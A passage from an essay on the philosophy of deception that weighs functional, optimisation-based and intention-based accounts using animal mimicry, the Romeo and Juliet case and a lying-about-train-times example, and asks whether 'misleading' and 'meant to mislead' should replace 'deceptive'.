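It is also unclear what the function of Ben's failed lie was. Krstić describes the function of the inheritance lie both as misleading you and as making you believe that you had an uncle in Nigeria. When what a liar says is false, making someone believe it misleads them. But Ben's "six" made Carol think the train left at six without misleading her. If a function is the first thing that an act is supposed to do, as Krstić holds, the failed lie seems to have performed its function.

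The functional account does better with unintended victims. Shakespeare's Juliet plays dead to fool her family, and Romeo believes she is dead because he never receives the message explaining her plan. Krstić says she deceives him, although she didn't mean to, because playing dead did what it was supposed to do. The regretful Ben also misleads the wrong person when he calls out the time to his sister and Carol overhears, but he had nothing to gain from anyone's error. The functional account can therefore distinguish his case from Juliet's. An intention-based account can too, if it requires only an intention to mislead someone, not necessarily the actual victim.

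Other functional accounts differ on whether deception has to succeed. *Deception as Mimicry*, which is also meant to cover every variety of deception, requires only that a trait have the function of producing a false representation, so a stick insect that no bird mistakes for a twig would still be a deceptive mimic. An earlier account by the same two philosophers required the misinformation to occur. The idea of function alone doesn't settle this, so each account has to specify separately whether the effect is required.

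### Optimising for inaccuracy

In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Zack Davis looks for the common factor in the process that selects a signal. He says he doesn't much care about tidy definitions of English words and is willing to split ordinary concepts if that helps. He is interested in the fact that something has optimised the predatory firefly's flash for "the inaccuracy of shared maps". A shared map is the set of associations between signals and states that senders and receivers rely on, such as that between a flash and a mate.

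He takes "reward" to mean only that rewarded behaviour happens more often. This lets him include natural selection and learning as well as planning. It also explains the first lie better than function does. The first liar had no earlier lies to copy, but she chose her words over others because they would mislead her neighbour. Choosing among possible sentences and selecting among existing signals are both ways of optimising, though only the second needs a history.

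Davis's property also matches the intent sense in the mixed cases. Ben's failed lie has the property because he picked the time he expected would mislead Carol, while his honest mistake lacks it because he picked the time he expected would inform her. Another reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* suggests why receivers might care about this difference: the question is less whom to punish than "what sort of optimization system is working against me?" Carol has more to fear from Ben's future statements after a failed lie than after an honest mistake.

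Davis doesn't give a formula for the property. A formula would have to specify what the inaccuracy is measured against, since prey that have adapted to the predators already have the odds right. Davis relies here on Skyrms and Barrett's view that the flash still means "mate", so his proposal needs their theory of meaning.

The formula would also have to separate what the process rewards from how the reward comes about. Natural selection rewards the predator for meals, not for false beliefs. To say that it optimises for inaccuracy, we have to show that the flash would bring fewer meals if it didn't mislead. This is much like asking whether a salesman would still hide the car's faulty brakes if the buyer would think they were sound anyway. So the most promising version of Davis's idea may be a generalisation of the test for intention, with natural selection or a learning process in place of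 the agent's reasons.

### Is there a single concept to formalise?

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology* (2020) that we generally base our judgments of what is deceptive on human behaviour, and that there may be "no neat, unitary concept" behind them. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes this passage.

This would explain why the disputes about animals are so hard to settle. When a person lies for gain, there is usually a false statement, an intention to mislead, a false belief, a benefit to the liar and a loss to the victim. In other species, some of these features can occur without the others. The adult babbler that calls its young away from danger misleads them for their own good, and the firefly's flash benefits the predator even when it improves the prey's probabilities. Because the human case includes all the features, we can't use it to decide which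 of them a definition of deception should keep.

Some evidence comes from vocabulary. Hopper and colleagues studied how similar people judged 46 terms related to deception to be. They used multidimensional scaling, which places terms closer together the more similar people judge them to be. The features that distinguished terms in different places included how people evaluated the behaviour, how easily someone could detect it and whether it was premeditated. The terms also fell into six families: fictions, playings, lies, crimes, masks and "unlies".

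These results fit O'Connor's suggestion but don't establish it. The study shows that people distinguish words for deception partly by premeditation, but people could still have a single concept that covers them all, just as "murder" and "manslaughter" differ in premeditation though both refer to killing.

The ordinary concept may also be a matter of degree. In the experiments on self-deception, most participants added up several features instead of applying a strict definition. If people judge deception in the same way, a successful lie is a very good example of it, an honest and correct answer isn't an example at all, and the two mixed cases are somewhere in between. A weighted sum of intention and effect, which seemed arbitrary as a measure of deception, could then describe how typical an example people consider a statement to be. But the sum wouldn't show which feature was missing, because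 two statements could score the same, one because nobody believed it and the other because the speaker didn't mean to deceive anyone.

O'Connor's doubt is also about our judgments, not about what we can define. In everyday speech, "heavy" can mean that something weighs a lot or that it weighs a lot for its size. Physicists defined weight and density separately instead of looking for one quantity to cover both, and people still use "heavy" in both senses.

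### Would two words be better?

The commenter under the police-interview post recommended different terms for the two senses. A reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* made a similar suggestion, because words like "deceptive" and "lie" are so closely tied to social judgment. If Carol calls Ben's honest mistake deceptive, he will probably hear it as an accusation, even if she explains that she is only describing its effect.

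Researchers already draw some of these distinctions in their terminology. Fallis and Lewis use "functional deception" for animals that have evolved to mislead without intending to. Krstić's theory is designed to unify deception, but it still gives "misleading", "deceptive" and "deception" separate technical meanings.

One objection to using a separate term for each sense is that the verb "deceive" joins the act and its effect. If we replaced the word, we might lose this combined notion, which victims of fraud most often need.

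But it is easier to build the joint notion from the separate ones than to do the reverse. If we know whether a message misled someone and whether its sender meant it to, we can work out all 16 possible classifications of the four cases, but if we know only whether both conditions hold, we can work out just four, two of which are "always" and "never". The objection is correct that deceiving someone takes more than misleading them and meaning to. When Carol mistakes Ben's departure time for a platform number, both terms apply, but we would still have to add the condition that he misled her in the way he intended.

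The commenter originally used "deceptive" in the effect sense for information and in the intent sense for actions. That would avoid new terms, but general usage isn't that consistent. The FTC, for example, calls acts deceptive without asking about their purpose. Lawyers can live with the ambiguity because the legal tests that Klass describes specify what someone has to prove. Philosophers and AI researchers often have no such test. "Misleading" works well for the effect sense. For the intent sense, "deceitful" sounds more natural for people than for messages, but "meant to mislead" is clear enough.
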